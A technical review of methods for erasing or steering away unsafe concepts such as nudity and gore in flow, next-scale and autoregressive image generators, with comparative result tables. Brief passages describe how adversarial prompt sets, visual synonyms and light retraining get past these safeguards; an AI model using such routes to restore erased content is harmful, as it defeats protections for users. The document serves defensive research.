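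Grebe and colleagues left out Receler and STEREO, two older methods designed to resist attempts to restore an erased concept, because the methods or their available code did not work on Flux or Stable Diffusion 3.5. Run-time methods that replace activations in particular U-Net layers have the same problem.

### Methods built for flow models

Most of the newer methods keep ESD's idea of a teacher but change other parts of the training. EraseAnything (2025), the predecessor of Fan and colleagues' EraseAnything++, combines the velocity form of ESD with a penalty on attention to the concept's tokens. It shuffles the words of the prompt during training so that the model can't learn to ignore just one position. Another part of the loss protects unrelated concepts, which EraseAnything selects with a language model because T5's similarities are unreliable. EraseAnything++ adds a rule for conflicts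 between erasing and preserving, which removes part of any training step that would damage the preserved concepts by more than a set tolerance.

GEM came out of an attempt to understand EraseFlow (2025), which had the best results on Flux at the time. EraseFlow looks quite unlike ESD because its loss covers the entire path from noise to image and raises the probability that an unsafe prompt will follow a safe path. Grebe and colleagues simplified this loss in stages until only a plain velocity match between student and teacher remained. The share of unsafe images hardly changed, from 9.8% with the original loss to 8.5% with the simplest one, while repeated runs of the original varied by about 0.8 points. EraseFlow's loss was close to the older teacher-and-student recipe, though it had seemed to belong to a different theory.

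GEM then uses two distances, both measured on the unsafe prompt c:

d_pos = ‖v(c) − v*(safe prompt)‖

d_neg = ‖v(c) − v*(c)‖

loss = max(0, d_pos − η · d_neg)

GEM trains the student towards the teacher's output for a safe prompt, such as "fully dressed", and away from its output for the unsafe one. For nudity, it trains on the first 10 of 28 sampling steps, all taken from one run of the sampler, which makes it faster than ESD. Training takes about three and a half minutes on one A100 GPU, compared with 32 minutes for ESD and 12 seconds for UCE.

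Double Projections, the method of Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, repairs UCE's compromise. Let r be the part of the concept's vector c that no combination of the kept vectors can reproduce. The edit is

W = W_0 + W_0 (c* − c) rᵀ / ‖r‖²

Any kept vector is perpendicular to r, so the added term gives zero for it and its output is unchanged. For c itself, the output is W_0 c*, the neutral replacement. A separate projection can choose c* from a set of safe concepts. The guarantee covers only the output of one matrix, so it doesn't extend to the finished picture. On Stable Diffusion, kept concepts still changed slightly, which Zhang, Cheng and colleagues attribute to position information added to the text vectors. On Flux, editing the entrance layers avoids this.

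Differential Vector Erasure leaves the weights alone and corrects the velocity while the model runs. At each step it computes the difference between a safe anchor and the concept, then measures how far the user's own prompt points along it:

d = v(anchor) − v(concept)

s = v(user) · d / ‖d‖

If s falls below a threshold τ, the user's prompt is heading towards the concept, and the method adds γ · (τ − s) · d / ‖d‖ to the velocity. Otherwise it leaves the velocity unchanged. When Zhang, Zhong and colleagues applied the correction at every step regardless of s, detected body parts fell from 605 to 22, but the FID score worsened from 21.3 to 41.5. The method runs the network three times per step, which increases the time per image from 5.5 to 16.4 seconds.

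*FlowErase-RL* erases concepts with reinforcement learning. The model draws several pictures for each prompt, a nudity detector and CLIP rate them, and training makes the higher-rated pictures more likely. As erasure improves, part of the training shifts to a second reward for unrelated prompts. The method needs little from the generator beyond samples and their likelihoods. It also transferred in the other direction, to Stable Diffusion 1.4, where it cut detected body parts from 743 to 29 but raised FID from 34.9 to 56.4.

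### Nudity: the same methods with different scores

All four teams that tested nudity erasure used all or part of I2P, a collection of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, and NudeNet, a detector of exposed body parts. Two of the columns below count exposed body parts, and two give the share of images with at least one.

| Method | Fan and colleagues, body parts | Grebe and colleagues, images | Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, images | *FlowErase-RL*, body parts |
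|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 605 | 20.2% | 8.1% | 602 |
| ESD | 506 or 312, by variant | 17.6% | 4.6% | 419 |
| UCE | 173 | 18.7% | – | – |
| EraseAnything | 199 | 17.7% | 4.7% | 360 |
| EraseAnything++ | 182 | – | – | – |
| EraseFlow | – | 9.8% | – | – |
| Differential Vector Erasure | – | – | 2.4% | 201 |
| GEM | – | 6.8% | – | – |
| FlowErase-RL | – | – | – | 53 |

The first three teams used FLUX.1-dev, and the last used FLUX.1 Schnell, a faster version. Grebe and colleagues used only the 931 prompts related to nudity, which is why their starting rate was higher.

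Each team's own method did best or nearly best in its own test, so the scores for other teams' methods are more informative. Those scores vary between tests. EraseAnything cut the number of detected body parts by two-thirds in the test by Fan and colleagues and by 40% in *FlowErase-RL*, but it reduced unsafe images by only 12% in the test by Grebe and colleagues, who used the version its developers had released. The different measures may partly explain this, because the number of detected body parts can fall sharply while many images still show at least one.

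UCE's results differ even more. Fan and colleagues found that it removed 71% of detections but badly damaged ordinary pictures, raising FID from 21.3 to 30.7. Grebe and colleagues found that it barely reduced nudity and changed ordinary pictures less than any other method. The two teams probably ran quite different edits under the same name, so a claim that UCE does or doesn't work on Flux means little without a list of the edited layers.

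In the test by Fan and colleagues, armpits, bellies and feet made up 377 of the 605 body parts detected in images from unmodified Flux. Leaving these out reduces the total to 228 for unmodified Flux, 199 and 107 for the two variants of ESD, 76 for EraseAnything, and 58 each for UCE and EraseAnything++. A low total can also hide an increase in one category. *FlowErase-RL* has the lowest total of any method on Schnell, but detections of male genitalia rose from 4 to 11. Those numbers are small, but this is one of the categories that an erasure method most needs to reduce.

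In perhaps the most telling test, Grebe and colleagues generated 100 images from plain requests such as "a photo of naked person". NudeNet flagged 77 from unmodified Flux, 73 after UCE, 56 after ESD, 42 after either EraseAnything or EraseFlow, and 10 after GEM. GEM's stronger erasure changed the model more. Its FID against the unmodified model's images was 8.2, compared with 4.1 for ESD and 2.5 for UCE.

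The wording of the erased concept mattered almost as much as the method. When Grebe and colleagues erased "nudity naked erotic sexual" instead of "nudity", EraseFlow's unsafe rate on a harder set of pornographic prompts fell from 36.7% to 20.4%, while ESD's rose slightly, from 46.9% to 51.0%. A gentler setting of GEM reached 13.9% with the longer phrase, but its images matched ordinary prompts less well than before.

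### Objects, people and characters

Concepts with a clear name are easier to erase. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tested both closed-form methods on the same ten kinds of object in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Flux, one of the few comparisons of the two models by a single team. They used an image classifier to check whether the erased object still appeared and how often the other nine did.

| Model and method | Erased object still recognised | Drop in recognition of other objects |
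|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, ESD | 7.2% | 19.5 points |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, UCE | 7.8% | 6.7 points |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, Double Projections | 0.8% | 2.4 points |
| Flux, UCE | 23.9% | 2.2 points |
| Flux, Double Projections | 1.0% | 0.6 points |

Double Projections works about equally well on both models. UCE erases less on Flux but also does less harm, and its results vary widely by object. It removed five of the ten objects completely but left golf balls recognisable in 76% of images, gas pumps in 73% and churches in 63%. The edit also acts on different layers in Flux, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the layers.

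ESD also erases less thoroughly on Flux than on Stable Diffusion and does less damage to other objects, though this comparison is between results from different teams using different lists of objects. When Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested ESD on Flux with 12 objects, the erased object was still recognisable 26.3% of the time, while recognition of the others fell only from 88.3% to 83.3%. More training might well make ESD behave more as it does on Stable Diffusion.

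In the same test, Differential Vector Erasure left 3.3% of the erased objects and 86.3% of the others recognisable. *FlowErase-RL*, a paper by several of the same researchers, reports that on Schnell, Differential Vector Erasure kept only 19.4% of the original recognition rate for other objects. FlowErase-RL's method kept 98.1% and left 0.8% for the erased object. The two papers define their scores differently, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. The cause may be the threshold τ, an absolute number that Zhang, Zhong and colleagues chose on FLUX.1-dev, but this is uncertain because the same threshold worked on Stable Diffusion 3.5. In any case, a setting that works on one version of Flux may fail on another.

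To test the erasure of people and fictional characters, Grebe and colleagues used the multimodal model Gemini 2.5 Flash to check whether they were recognisable in 100 images. UCE completely removed Albert Einstein, Angela Merkel and the cartoon character Stitch, and left the cartoon character Son Goku recognisable in one image. It also preserved related characters best, with average recognition of 95% after either cartoon character was erased. ESD and GEM erased all four almost as thoroughly. EraseFlow also removed Merkel, but recognition of Nelson Mandela, Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama fell to 17%.

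So UCE works well on Flux when a concept depends on a name and poorly when it doesn't. This fits the edit's location in the entrance layers. Changing how those layers process "Stitch" blocks most routes to that character, but a prompt can lead to nudity without using any of the listed words. Gore was difficult for every method to erase. On risk-benchmark prompts mentioning blood, unmodified Flux produced unsafe images 83.9% of the time, and the best method, GEM, still did so 50.8% of the time.

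### Stable Diffusion 3.5 and video

There is less evidence from other flow models. Grebe and colleagues erased Stitch from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a smaller model than Flux. ESD left Stitch recognisable in 6 of 100 images and GEM in 2, while related characters remained recognisable in 83% and 90% of images. EraseFlow removed Stitch entirely but reduced the figure for related characters to 31%. It was also hard to control. Gemini still recognised Stitch in about 77% of images after 14 rounds of training, but in none after 15. Differential Vector Erasure, with its settings from Flux, cut nudity detections on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 277 to 77.

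In video, a concept missing from the opening frames can return later, because attention layers pass information between frames. Fan and colleagues extended EraseAnything++ to Open-Sora 2, an open video generator that, like Flux, combines flow, a transformer and T5. They applied the image losses to the first frame, then video versions of those losses to the whole clip. On detailed prompts describing nudity, the share of flagged frames fell from 58.6% to 17.3%. T2VUnlearning, an earlier method for video, reached 19.7%, but did slightly better than EraseAnything++ on a set of short prompts.

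As a measure of whether concepts return, among videos whose first tenth was free of nudity, 7.2% showed it later with the full method and 23.6% did without the losses on the whole clip. An image method applied frame by frame would therefore probably fail to remove a good deal of the nudity.

Video also needs different checks for damage from erasure. VideoEraser, another earlier method, scored best for smooth motion, largely because its videos barely moved. Real movement appeared in 19% of them, compared with 58% for unmodified Open-Sora and 56% for EraseAnything++.

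### Tests that lose their force on Flux

Most of these scores come from prompts that were not designed to defeat the erasure. In *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025) restored erased concepts in Flux with light retraining. They also found that adversarial tests built for Stable Diffusion are weak on Flux, so a good score on one may be misleading.

The measured weakness depends on the test. Fan and colleagues ran two older attacks on the same nine erased versions of Flux. One succeeded 11% to 36% of the time and the other 69% to 98%. The unmodified model's score is a useful check on such tests. In experiments by Grebe and colleagues, unmodified Flux produced nudity in 27% of images from one set of adversarial prompts, compared with 77% from plain requests. GEM reduced the adversarial figure to 1.7%, but plain requests still produced nudity in 10% of images.

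## Concept erasure moved to image generators that predict tokens

A flow model's velocity converts to a noise prediction with one line of algebra, so ESD's target needed little change for Flux. Generators that predict tokens have no such conversion. They output probabilities over a fixed set of codes, and each prediction depends on codes the model has already chosen. Both properties make diffusion erasure methods harder to apply, both in next-scale models such as Infinity and in models that produce an image one token at a time, such as DeepSeek's Janus-Pro.

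### Why the diffusion loss fails

A diffusion model that is slightly wrong at one step can often recover, because later steps revise the whole image. Infinity never revises a finished token map, so if fine-tuning causes the student to make an error in one map, it must generate the later maps from that error. If each of ten scales had a 10% chance of going wrong, with no way to recover, only about 35% of pictures would be free of errors. Infinity can correct some errors, because its original training flips up to 30% of the bits in a map. But when Zhong and colleagues matched student to teacher scale by scale, the errors exceeded what the model could correct.

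ESD also subtracts one prediction from another, which works for noise but can produce invalid probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives one bit of a token a probability of 0.3 for the neutral prompt and 0.9 for the concept. With γ = 1, ESD's target is 0.3 − (0.9 − 0.3) = −0.3, which isn't a probability. Zhong and colleagues found that adding and subtracting Infinity's predictions like this often ruined the image. The subtraction works on logits, the raw scores that a network computes before converting them to probabilities. In this example, the logits are −0.85 and 2.20, so the target is −0.85 − 3.05 = −3.90, or a probability of about 0.02.

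### S-VARE: repairing the recipe for Infinity

The method of Zhong and colleagues, S-VARE, changes the diffusion recipe in three ways. The first is the context. They tried giving the student the tokens that the original model had produced for the unsafe prompt, which reduced the collapse but still left poor pictures. Tokens produced for a neutral prompt worked much better. The loss at scale i becomes

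‖p(r_i | safe tokens, unsafe prompt) − p*(r_i | safe tokens, neutral prompt)‖²

where p* is the original model. Teacher and student now continue from the same safe picture, so the student only has to learn to treat "naked" as the teacher treats "with a bikini".

The second change replaces squared error with a filtered cross-entropy. The 2-billion-parameter version of Infinity represents each token as 32 bits and predicts each bit separately. S-VARE treats the teacher's bits as correct and counts a bit as wrong if the student gives the teacher's value a probability below one half. A token contributes to the loss only if more than 25% of its bits are wrong. The filter would skip a token with 5 wrong bits, which Infinity can usually correct itself, but would keep one with 12.

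The last change is a preservation loss. The student also receives the neutral prompt, and the loss penalises the KL divergence between the student's probabilities and the original model's. Training takes 50 pairs of prompts and 500 steps on one GPU.

| Method on Infinity-2B | Unsafe body parts | Harmless body parts | FID after nudity erasure | Churches recognised after church erasure | Other objects recognised |
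|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 158 | 112 | 31.1 | 94.2% | 76.0% |
| UCE | 122 | 100 | 37.8 | 92.8% | 71.2% |
| ESD-x | 26 | 6 | 33.8 | 3.8% | 58.1% |
| Safe context with squared error | 32 | 34 | 33.7 | 9.8% | 68.9% |
| S-VARE | 5 | 57 | 32.8 | 4.4% | 75.7% |

ESD-x, the variant of ESD that trains the cross-attention layers, removes most of the nudity. But detections of harmless body parts such as feet also fall from 112 to 6, which suggests that it damages pictures of people in general. With S-VARE, 57 of these detections remain. Some of that drop is probably a legitimate result of removing nudity, because clothes also cover bellies and armpits.

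Zhong and colleagues ran the older methods only inside their own framework, with the safe context already in place, so the table compares loss functions. It doesn't show how ESD would perform on Infinity without the safe context, or how much of S-VARE's success comes from that context, which the trained baselines share. The squared-error row suggests that the safe context alone is enough for a usable method and that the new losses mainly reduce the damage. The filter contributes little. Removing it lowered the success rate of Ring-A-Bell, a set of adversarial prompts, from 7.4% to 7.2% and raised FID from 32.8 to 33.6.

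UCE's failure is more surprising because Infinity has the cross-attention matrices that UCE edits and that Flux lacks. UCE still barely worked, so having the layer that a method edits doesn't guarantee that the method will work. Zhong and colleagues think it failed because the T5 encoder and the image transformer are robust to small changes in word vectors, but they didn't test either explanation.

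### Models that generate one token at a time

Janus-Pro is a language model that can also generate image tokens, so it has no separate text encoder and no cross-attention. *EAR* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) first tried ESD's loss on randomly chosen image tokens. Parts of the picture became incoherent, and a model trained to forget "nudity" still responded to "naked".

EAR trains the student model's predictions for an unsafe prompt towards the original model's predictions for a replacement prompt. It adds up the loss over a window of consecutive tokens before changing any weights, because a single token covers too small a patch of the image to show whether the concept is present. It ignores windows with a loss below 0.05, on the assumption that they have little to do with the concept. The best window length was 100 tokens for nudity, 48 for churches and 24 for Van Gogh's style.

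Of 1,539 prompts that hint at nudity, 888 produced it before erasure and 382 after, which is still about a quarter of the prompts. FID doubled from 25.4 to 50.4, so the images also changed a great deal. Church and Van Gogh erasure worked better. The classifiers still found the concept in 11% and 8% of images, and FID rose only to 29.6 and 32.3. Such counts are hard to interpret because Janus-Pro often draws a blue sky above a dark silhouette when it fails to interpret a prompt, both before and after erasure, so some images may lack nudity only for that reason.

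Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *OBLIVIATE*, traced part of EAR's damage to the context. EAR compares predictions from separately generated images. At the same position in the sequence, one model may be drawing a shoulder while the other is drawing sky, and the difference between them then says little about nudity. Their method, Obliviate, has the teacher generate one image for the unsafe prompt and uses its tokens as the context for every prediction. The target at position k is ESD's formula in logits:

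z_target = z*(tokens before k, ∅) − η · [z*(tokens before k, c) − z*(tokens before k, ∅)]

The student then matches the probabilities given by these logits. The causal mask lets it train on every position of the image in one pass. Updates to isolated tokens had not erased the Coca-Cola logo after 40 training steps, while full-image updates showed results within 20. Matching the whole distribution also protects image quality, because several tokens can produce nearly the same patch and the student isn't trained to favour one of them. When Shakibania and colleagues trained on single target tokens, FID on one model was worse, at 23.2 rather than 15.4.

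Obliviate uses unsafe tokens as context and S-VARE uses safe ones, but in both methods the teacher and student continue from the same picture, which seems to be the essential fix. Unsafe context might have a further advantage, since it trains the student to move away from an unsafe picture it has already begun, but no experiment compares the two choices within one method.

Shakibania and colleagues tested Obliviate on Janus-Pro and on two larger image-and-text models, Liquid and Emu3-Gen. The figures show the percentage of images in which a detector found the concept. T2I-RiskyPrompt is a set of unsafe prompts checked by people.

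| Model and method | Nudity, T2I-RiskyPrompt | Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | Gore | Coca-Cola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid | 45.8% | 91.6% | 87.7% | 94.6% |
| Liquid, Obliviate | 3.7% | 3.2% | 39.1% | 5.2% |
| Emu3-Gen | 45.9% | 82.1% | 86.9% | 98.7% |
| Emu3-Gen, Obliviate | 5.0% | 11.6% | 56.8% | 4.1% |
| Janus-Pro | 62.1% | 55.8% | 94.7% | 87.8% |
| Janus-Pro, EAR | 28.3% | 11.6% | 88.1% | 85.6% |
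| Janus-Pro, Obliviate | 18.1% | 1.1% | 77.8% | 0.2% |

The nudity figures for EAR come from the weights its developers released, and they agree fairly well with the developers' own results, including the loss of image quality. FID was 31.6 with EAR, compared with 12.4 for unmodified Janus-Pro and 12.3 after Obliviate. Shakibania and colleagues trained EAR themselves to erase gore and Coca-Cola, and it had almost no effect.

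On Janus-Pro, Obliviate nearly eliminates nudity on Ring-A-Bell but leaves it in 18.1% of images from the less contrived prompts. GEM showed the same pattern on Flux, so a low score on adversarial prompts again doesn't reliably predict results on ordinary requests. Gore remains hard to erase, as it was on Flux. Erasing several concepts together is also difficult. Janus-Pro stopped producing the erased objects when there were only one or two kinds, but with five the average detection rate was 47.6%.

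As on Flux, the results depend on how the target is worded, and the best wording varies by concept. Erasing "Coca-Cola logo" from Emu3-Gen left the logo in 4.1% of images, while erasing a detailed description of white script on a red background left it in 91.2%. For nudity, on the same model, a longer description gave an average detection rate of 4.8%, compared with 27.8% for a short one.

### Training on pairs of pictures

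Han, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *VCE*, trained on whole images, which avoided the problem of choosing a target for each token. They used LlamaGen, an image generator built on the architecture of the Llama language models. LlamaGen produced pictures of the unsafe concept, a second model described each picture without the unsafe parts, and LlamaGen drew a new picture from that description. For nudity, this gave 800 pairs of pictures meant to show similar scenes with and without it.

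The training is a version of direct preference optimisation, a method for teaching language models which of two answers people prefer. Let a(y) be the average change in log-probability per token of image y, relative to the original model. The loss is

−log σ(β · [a(safe image) − a(unsafe image)])

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the safe image becomes more likely relative to the unsafe one. The ordinary version adds up the tokens instead of averaging them. In an image of 1,000 tokens, a change of only 0.01 per token then adds up to 10, and Han and colleagues found that training collapsed. They also drop words from the prompt at random, so that the model learns from the contrast between pictures and relies less on particular words.

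On the I2P prompts, VCE reduced the number of detected body parts from 269 to 46. Without the harmless categories, the count fell from 101 to 11. CRE, a method that edits activations while the model runs, had almost the same total, 47, but 34 of its detections were female breasts, compared with 5 for VCE. Erasing objects had mixed results. After Han and colleagues erased cars, a classifier recognised a car in 4.7% of the images meant to show one and correctly classified 97.5% of the images of four animals. After they erased dogs, the corresponding figures were 19.8% and 63.8%, so the edit also damaged other classes.

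The procedure also worked on Flux, where it reduced detections from 605 to 190, compared with 199 for EraseAnything. This kind of procedure is probably easier to transfer between types of generator than one that needs a target for each prediction, because pairs of pictures don't depend on how a model generates.

### Whether the first scale fixes the meaning

S-VARE trains on all of Infinity's scales. In *SACE*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a mistake because the first scale, a single token, determines a picture's meaning and later scales only add detail. They call this an axiom, but they offer evidence from a prompt containing the word "nude", for which they measured how much each scale's attention to the word exceeded the previous scale's. The value was 0.045 at the first scale and close to zero at the next three, and later scales reached about a ten-thousandth of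 the first value.

This measurement can't support such a strong claim. It records only increases in attention, so a scale that attends to "nude" as much as the previous scale scores zero. Infinity applies cross-attention to the prompt at every scale, so a concept could keep influencing the picture even if attention to it never rose. Yang and colleagues also point out that the first token influences all 4,096 positions of a 64 by 64 map, while a token in a 6 by 6 map influences far fewer. But together, the 36 tokens in the 6 by 6 map also cover the whole picture.

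SACE applies its erasure loss to the first scale only. The loss moves the logits for the unsafe prompt towards those for a neutral one, and a penalty keeps the probabilities from becoming so even that the model picks tokens almost at random. A preservation loss keeps the next three scales close to the original. Ring-A-Bell prompts succeeded 67.4% of the time against the unmodified model and 44.6% after SACE. When Yang and colleagues extended erasure to all scales, the rate was 51.6%. They take this as support for erasing at the first scale alone, though they acknowledge that erasure at the later scales was competing with the preservation loss. A fair test would also have adjusted the preservation loss.

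The more practical dispute is over how well S-VARE works. Yang and colleagues say that S-VARE and EAR both erased concepts incompletely when they reproduced them, but they give figures only for S-VARE. They describe S-VARE as closed-source, although the paper by Zhong and colleagues links to code, and they wrote their own version for Infinity-8B. In 100 images from prompts that asked for nudity, their human judges saw nudity 97.7% of the time with the unmodified model, 80.9% after S-VARE and 17.5% after SACE. On Ring-A-Bell, S-VARE made no improvement, with an attack success rate of 69.1%. Zhong and colleagues had reported a fall from 75.9% to 7.4% on the smaller model.

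The localisation study by Jiang and colleagues includes another test of S-VARE on the 8-billion-parameter model. All three teams used I2P, which allows a rough comparison of how many unsafe detections S-VARE removed.

| Test of S-VARE | Model | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Infinity-2B | 362 | 97 | 73% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Infinity-8B | 211 | 82 | 61% |
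| Yang and colleagues | Infinity-8B | 282 | 152 | 46% |

The two tests on the larger model gave different results even though the papers share an author, Nanxiang Jiang. Part of the gap may come from how each team counted body parts, and the settings are another likely cause. Yang and colleagues copied S-VARE's training details from the smaller model, yet they note that SACE needs a different balance of losses at each size. Every method they tried also did poorly in their setup. For churches, S-VARE and the older methods all left recognition at 88% or higher, and SACE lowered it only to 65%, whereas several methods had gone below 10% in the original S-VARE tests. The reproduction is good evidence that S-VARE doesn't carry over to a larger Infinity without tuning, but weak evidence that it would fail there even with tuning.

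The results of Jiang and colleagues also partly support the idea behind SACE. Of the concept signal that their method targets, 94.7% lies in important layers at the first two scales. They tested whether these places matter by intervening on them, which gives stronger evidence than an attention map. When they replaced the text input at the 5% of places that responded most strongly to the concept, the CLIP score between picture and concept fell from 0.284 to 0.185, compared with 0.282 when they replaced it at the 5% that responded most weakly.

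However, choosing scales alone wasn't enough for good erasure. Fine-tuning restricted only by scale left 159 of 211 nudity detections and raised FID from 29.3 to 48.2. Restricting it by layer as well left 87, compared with 75 for the full method, which also selects image positions. This suggests that a method should select layers as carefully as scales, although it didn't test SACE directly, since SACE uses different losses. S-VARE's scores have held up less well than its first repair, the safe context, which Jiang and colleagues use in their own fine-tuning and in their versions of ESD and EraseAnything for Infinity.

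### Masked image generators

None of these six teams tested a masked generator, a family that includes MaskGIT, Muse, the open image model Meissonic, and MMaDA, which generates both text and images by unmasking. These models also predict probabilities over tokens, so ESD's subtraction would have to use logits. In MaskGIT, once the sampler accepts a token, it stays in place and influences all later ones, so errors from fine-tuning could build up from pass to pass much as they do from scale to scale.

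The shared context should be easier to provide in a masked generator, which learns from images with some tokens hidden. The teacher and student can receive the same partly masked grid, just as they receive the same noisy image in diffusion. Training could not use every position of an image at once, as Obliviate does, because only the hidden tokens have predictions to compare. S-VARE's bit filter would not carry over to MaskGIT either, because MaskGIT predicts whole codes rather than separate bits.

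## Steering image generators away from unsafe content during sampling

Steering corrects an image generator during sampling and, unlike concept erasure, doesn't change its weights. A developer can add it to an existing model and adjust its strength for each request. But each correction has to fit the sampler's steps, so how well steering works depends on the kind of generator.

### Safe Latent Diffusion

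Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) proposed an early method of this kind in *Safe Latent Diffusion* and also compiled the I2P prompts. They had found that Stable Diffusion often generates nudity that nobody asked for. Prompts of the form "<country> body" produced nude images 35% of the time on average across 50 countries, and more than 75% of the time for Japan. A filter that looks for sexual words would let all of these prompts through.

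To the two noise predictions of classifier-free guidance, for the user's prompt p and the empty prompt ∅, Safe Latent Diffusion adds a third, for a text S that lists unwanted content such as violence, nudity and drug use. The combined prediction is

ε(∅) + s · [ε(p) − ε(∅) − γ], with γ = μ · [ε(S) − ε(∅)]

Here s is the usual guidance strength, and μ has a separate value for each element of the compressed image. It is zero where ε(p) − ε(S) reaches a threshold λ, since the prompt is not pulling that element towards the unwanted content. Elsewhere, μ is s_S · |ε(p) − ε(S)|, capped at 1. (The formula in the paper has a maximum where this cap needs a minimum, but the text describes a cap.)

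Suppose s = 7.5, λ = 0.01 and s_S = 1,000, and one element has predictions of 0.2 for the empty prompt, 0.5 for the user's prompt and 0.6 for the unwanted content. The difference of −0.1 is below the threshold λ, so μ is capped at 1 and γ is 0.4. The combined prediction is 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.3 − 0.4) = −0.55, compared with 2.45 without the correction. If the prediction for the unwanted content were 0.1, the difference would be 0.4, which is above the threshold, so the element would stay at 2.45.

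Two further settings depend on the sampler taking many steps. A warm-up period leaves the first steps uncorrected so the composition can settle, and a momentum term strengthens corrections that stay in the same direction from step to step. Both make sense because a diffusion model revises the whole image at every step. A correction can start late and still remove something that has begun to form, and later steps blend the change into its surroundings.

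### The same guidance on a velocity

This formula carries over to a flow model in the same way as ESD's target, because the difference between two noise predictions is (1 − t) times the difference between the corresponding velocities. The threshold on velocities becomes λ / (1 − t), and s_S becomes (1 − t) · s_S. At t = 0.9, a threshold of 0.01 on noise corresponds to 0.1 on velocity, so a developer who kept 0.01 would leave more of the picture uncorrected early in sampling.

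*AEGIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Safe Latent Diffusion on a diffusion model and a flow model. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it lowered the share of I2P images flagged for nudity from 45% to between 40% and 24%, depending on its strength. On FLUX.1-dev, the share fell only from 37.00% to 34.33%. A plain negative prompt, which replaces the empty prompt with the unwanted concept, lowered the Flux share to 16.42%, so guidance itself can do more on Flux. However, it also damaged ordinary pictures, raising FID from 67.5 to 85.5. Differential Vector Erasure, the run-time method for Flux described earlier, closely resembles Safe Latent Diffusion but uses a threshold chosen for velocities, and it had a much larger effect. The weak result for Safe Latent Diffusion on Flux is therefore more likely due to its settings than to the flow model.

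### Steering attention

Huang and colleagues developed AEGIS to counter prompts that avoid unsafe words but describe something that looks the same, such as spilled red paint for blood. The method acts on attention heads, the parallel units in each attention layer. It compares each head's output for a prompt with its output for an anchor prompt, such as "A photo of a nude person". A sparse regression, trained on 60 unsafe and 60 safe prompts, picks out the heads whose similarity to the anchor best predicts an unsafe picture. For violence on Stable Diffusion 1.4, about 10% of the heads accounted for nearly 70% of the signal.

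During sampling, the method changes the output v of each chosen head to

v − α · ω · ‖v‖ · â, with ω = min(1, max(0, cos(v, a) / β))

where a is the head's output for the anchor and â is the same vector scaled to length 1. For nudity, α is 6 and β is 0.01. The gate ω is therefore fully open at a similarity of only 0.01, which makes it close to an on-off switch. A head output of length 1 with a similarity of 0.5 to the anchor ends up at 0.5 − 6 = −5.5 in the anchor's direction.

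To move AEGIS to a new model, Huang and colleagues kept the anchor prompts, the regression procedure and the steering rule, but searched for the heads again. The table gives the percentage of images flagged for nudity. MMA-Diffusion, like Ring-A-Bell, is a set of adversarial prompts.

| Model and defence | I2P | MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell | Visual synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 45% | 73% | 94% | 98% |
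| Stable Diffusion 1.4, AEGIS | 2% | 1% | 9% | 3% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 33% | 31% | 82% | 54% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, AEGIS | 2% | 1% | 17% | 2% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 37.0% | 39.0% | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| FLUX.1-dev, Safe Latent Diffusion | 34.3% | 32.8% | 85.1% | 70.2% |
| FLUX.1-dev, negative prompt | 16.4% | 16.4% | 68.7% | 67.2% |
| FLUX.1-dev, AEGIS | 13.4% | 7.5% | 47.8% | 39.7% |

The procedure also works on Flux, but much less effectively. On I2P, it cuts nudity from 37.00% to 13.43%, and prompts with visual synonyms still get past it 40% of the time, compared with 2% or 3% on the older models. Huang and colleagues list one strength per concept rather than one per model, so a value that suits Stable Diffusion may be too weak for Flux. Ordinary images hardly change, with FID rising from 67.5 to 67.6.

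The Flux test also seems to be small. On I2P, the rates for all the defended versions match whole numbers of images out of 67, but the unmodified model's 37.00% does not, so it probably comes from a different set of images. If the defended versions were tested on 67 images, AEGIS left 9 unsafe images and the negative prompt left 11, which is no real difference. AEGIS's advantage is clearer on the adversarial prompts and in image quality. The detector also counted bare feet, armpits and bellies as nudity, which inflates all the rates.

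Picking the right heads matters for image quality. When Huang and colleagues steered random heads in Stable Diffusion 1.4, nudity also fell to 1% or less, but FID rose to 260, meaning the pictures were ruined.

Azam, Rahmani and Akhtar (2026), in *Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, designed their method for flow transformers from the start. At each step, the network first runs normally, and the method records its attention maps, which hold the weights that each position gives to the others. It then looks for new maps φ that minimise

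‖φ − φ_safe‖² + λ · ⟨φ, W⟩ + (1/η) · KL(φ ‖ φ_original)

The first term keeps the attention maps close to a safe reference from the base model. The second term penalises attention patterns that accompany unsafe pictures. W, which comes from a regression on labelled examples, marks these patterns. The last term limits the total change. After five small optimisation steps, the network runs again with the new maps, and the sampler uses the resulting velocity.

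Azam and colleagues tested this defence on FLUX.1-dev with a LoRA trained to produce sexual images. NudeNet found nudity in 56.3% of I2P images without the defence and 39.6% with it. On SneakyPrompts, a set of adversarial prompts, the rate fell only from 81.5% to 70.5%. Erasure methods applied to the same model did worse on I2P, at 47.2% to 59.4%. The vision-language model Qwen-VL flagged only 8.1% of the I2P images without the defence and 1.7% with it. The relative reduction on I2P is therefore 30% by NudeNet and 79% by Qwen-VL.

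Steering can counteract an adapter because it acts on the model with the adapter applied. Users can switch steering off on their own computers, so it would mainly help a service that runs adapters supplied by its customers.

### Repairing the picture midway

*GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) corrects the image itself rather than the model's predictions. In the last two sampling steps, the system decodes the unfinished image and passes it to an auditor, a classifier that detects nudity and violence and marks where they appear. An inpainter, a model that redraws part of an image, then proposes five repairs of the marked region. The system accepts the best one only if the auditor rates it safer than the original and good enough in quality and fidelity to the prompt. Sampling then continues from the repaired image.

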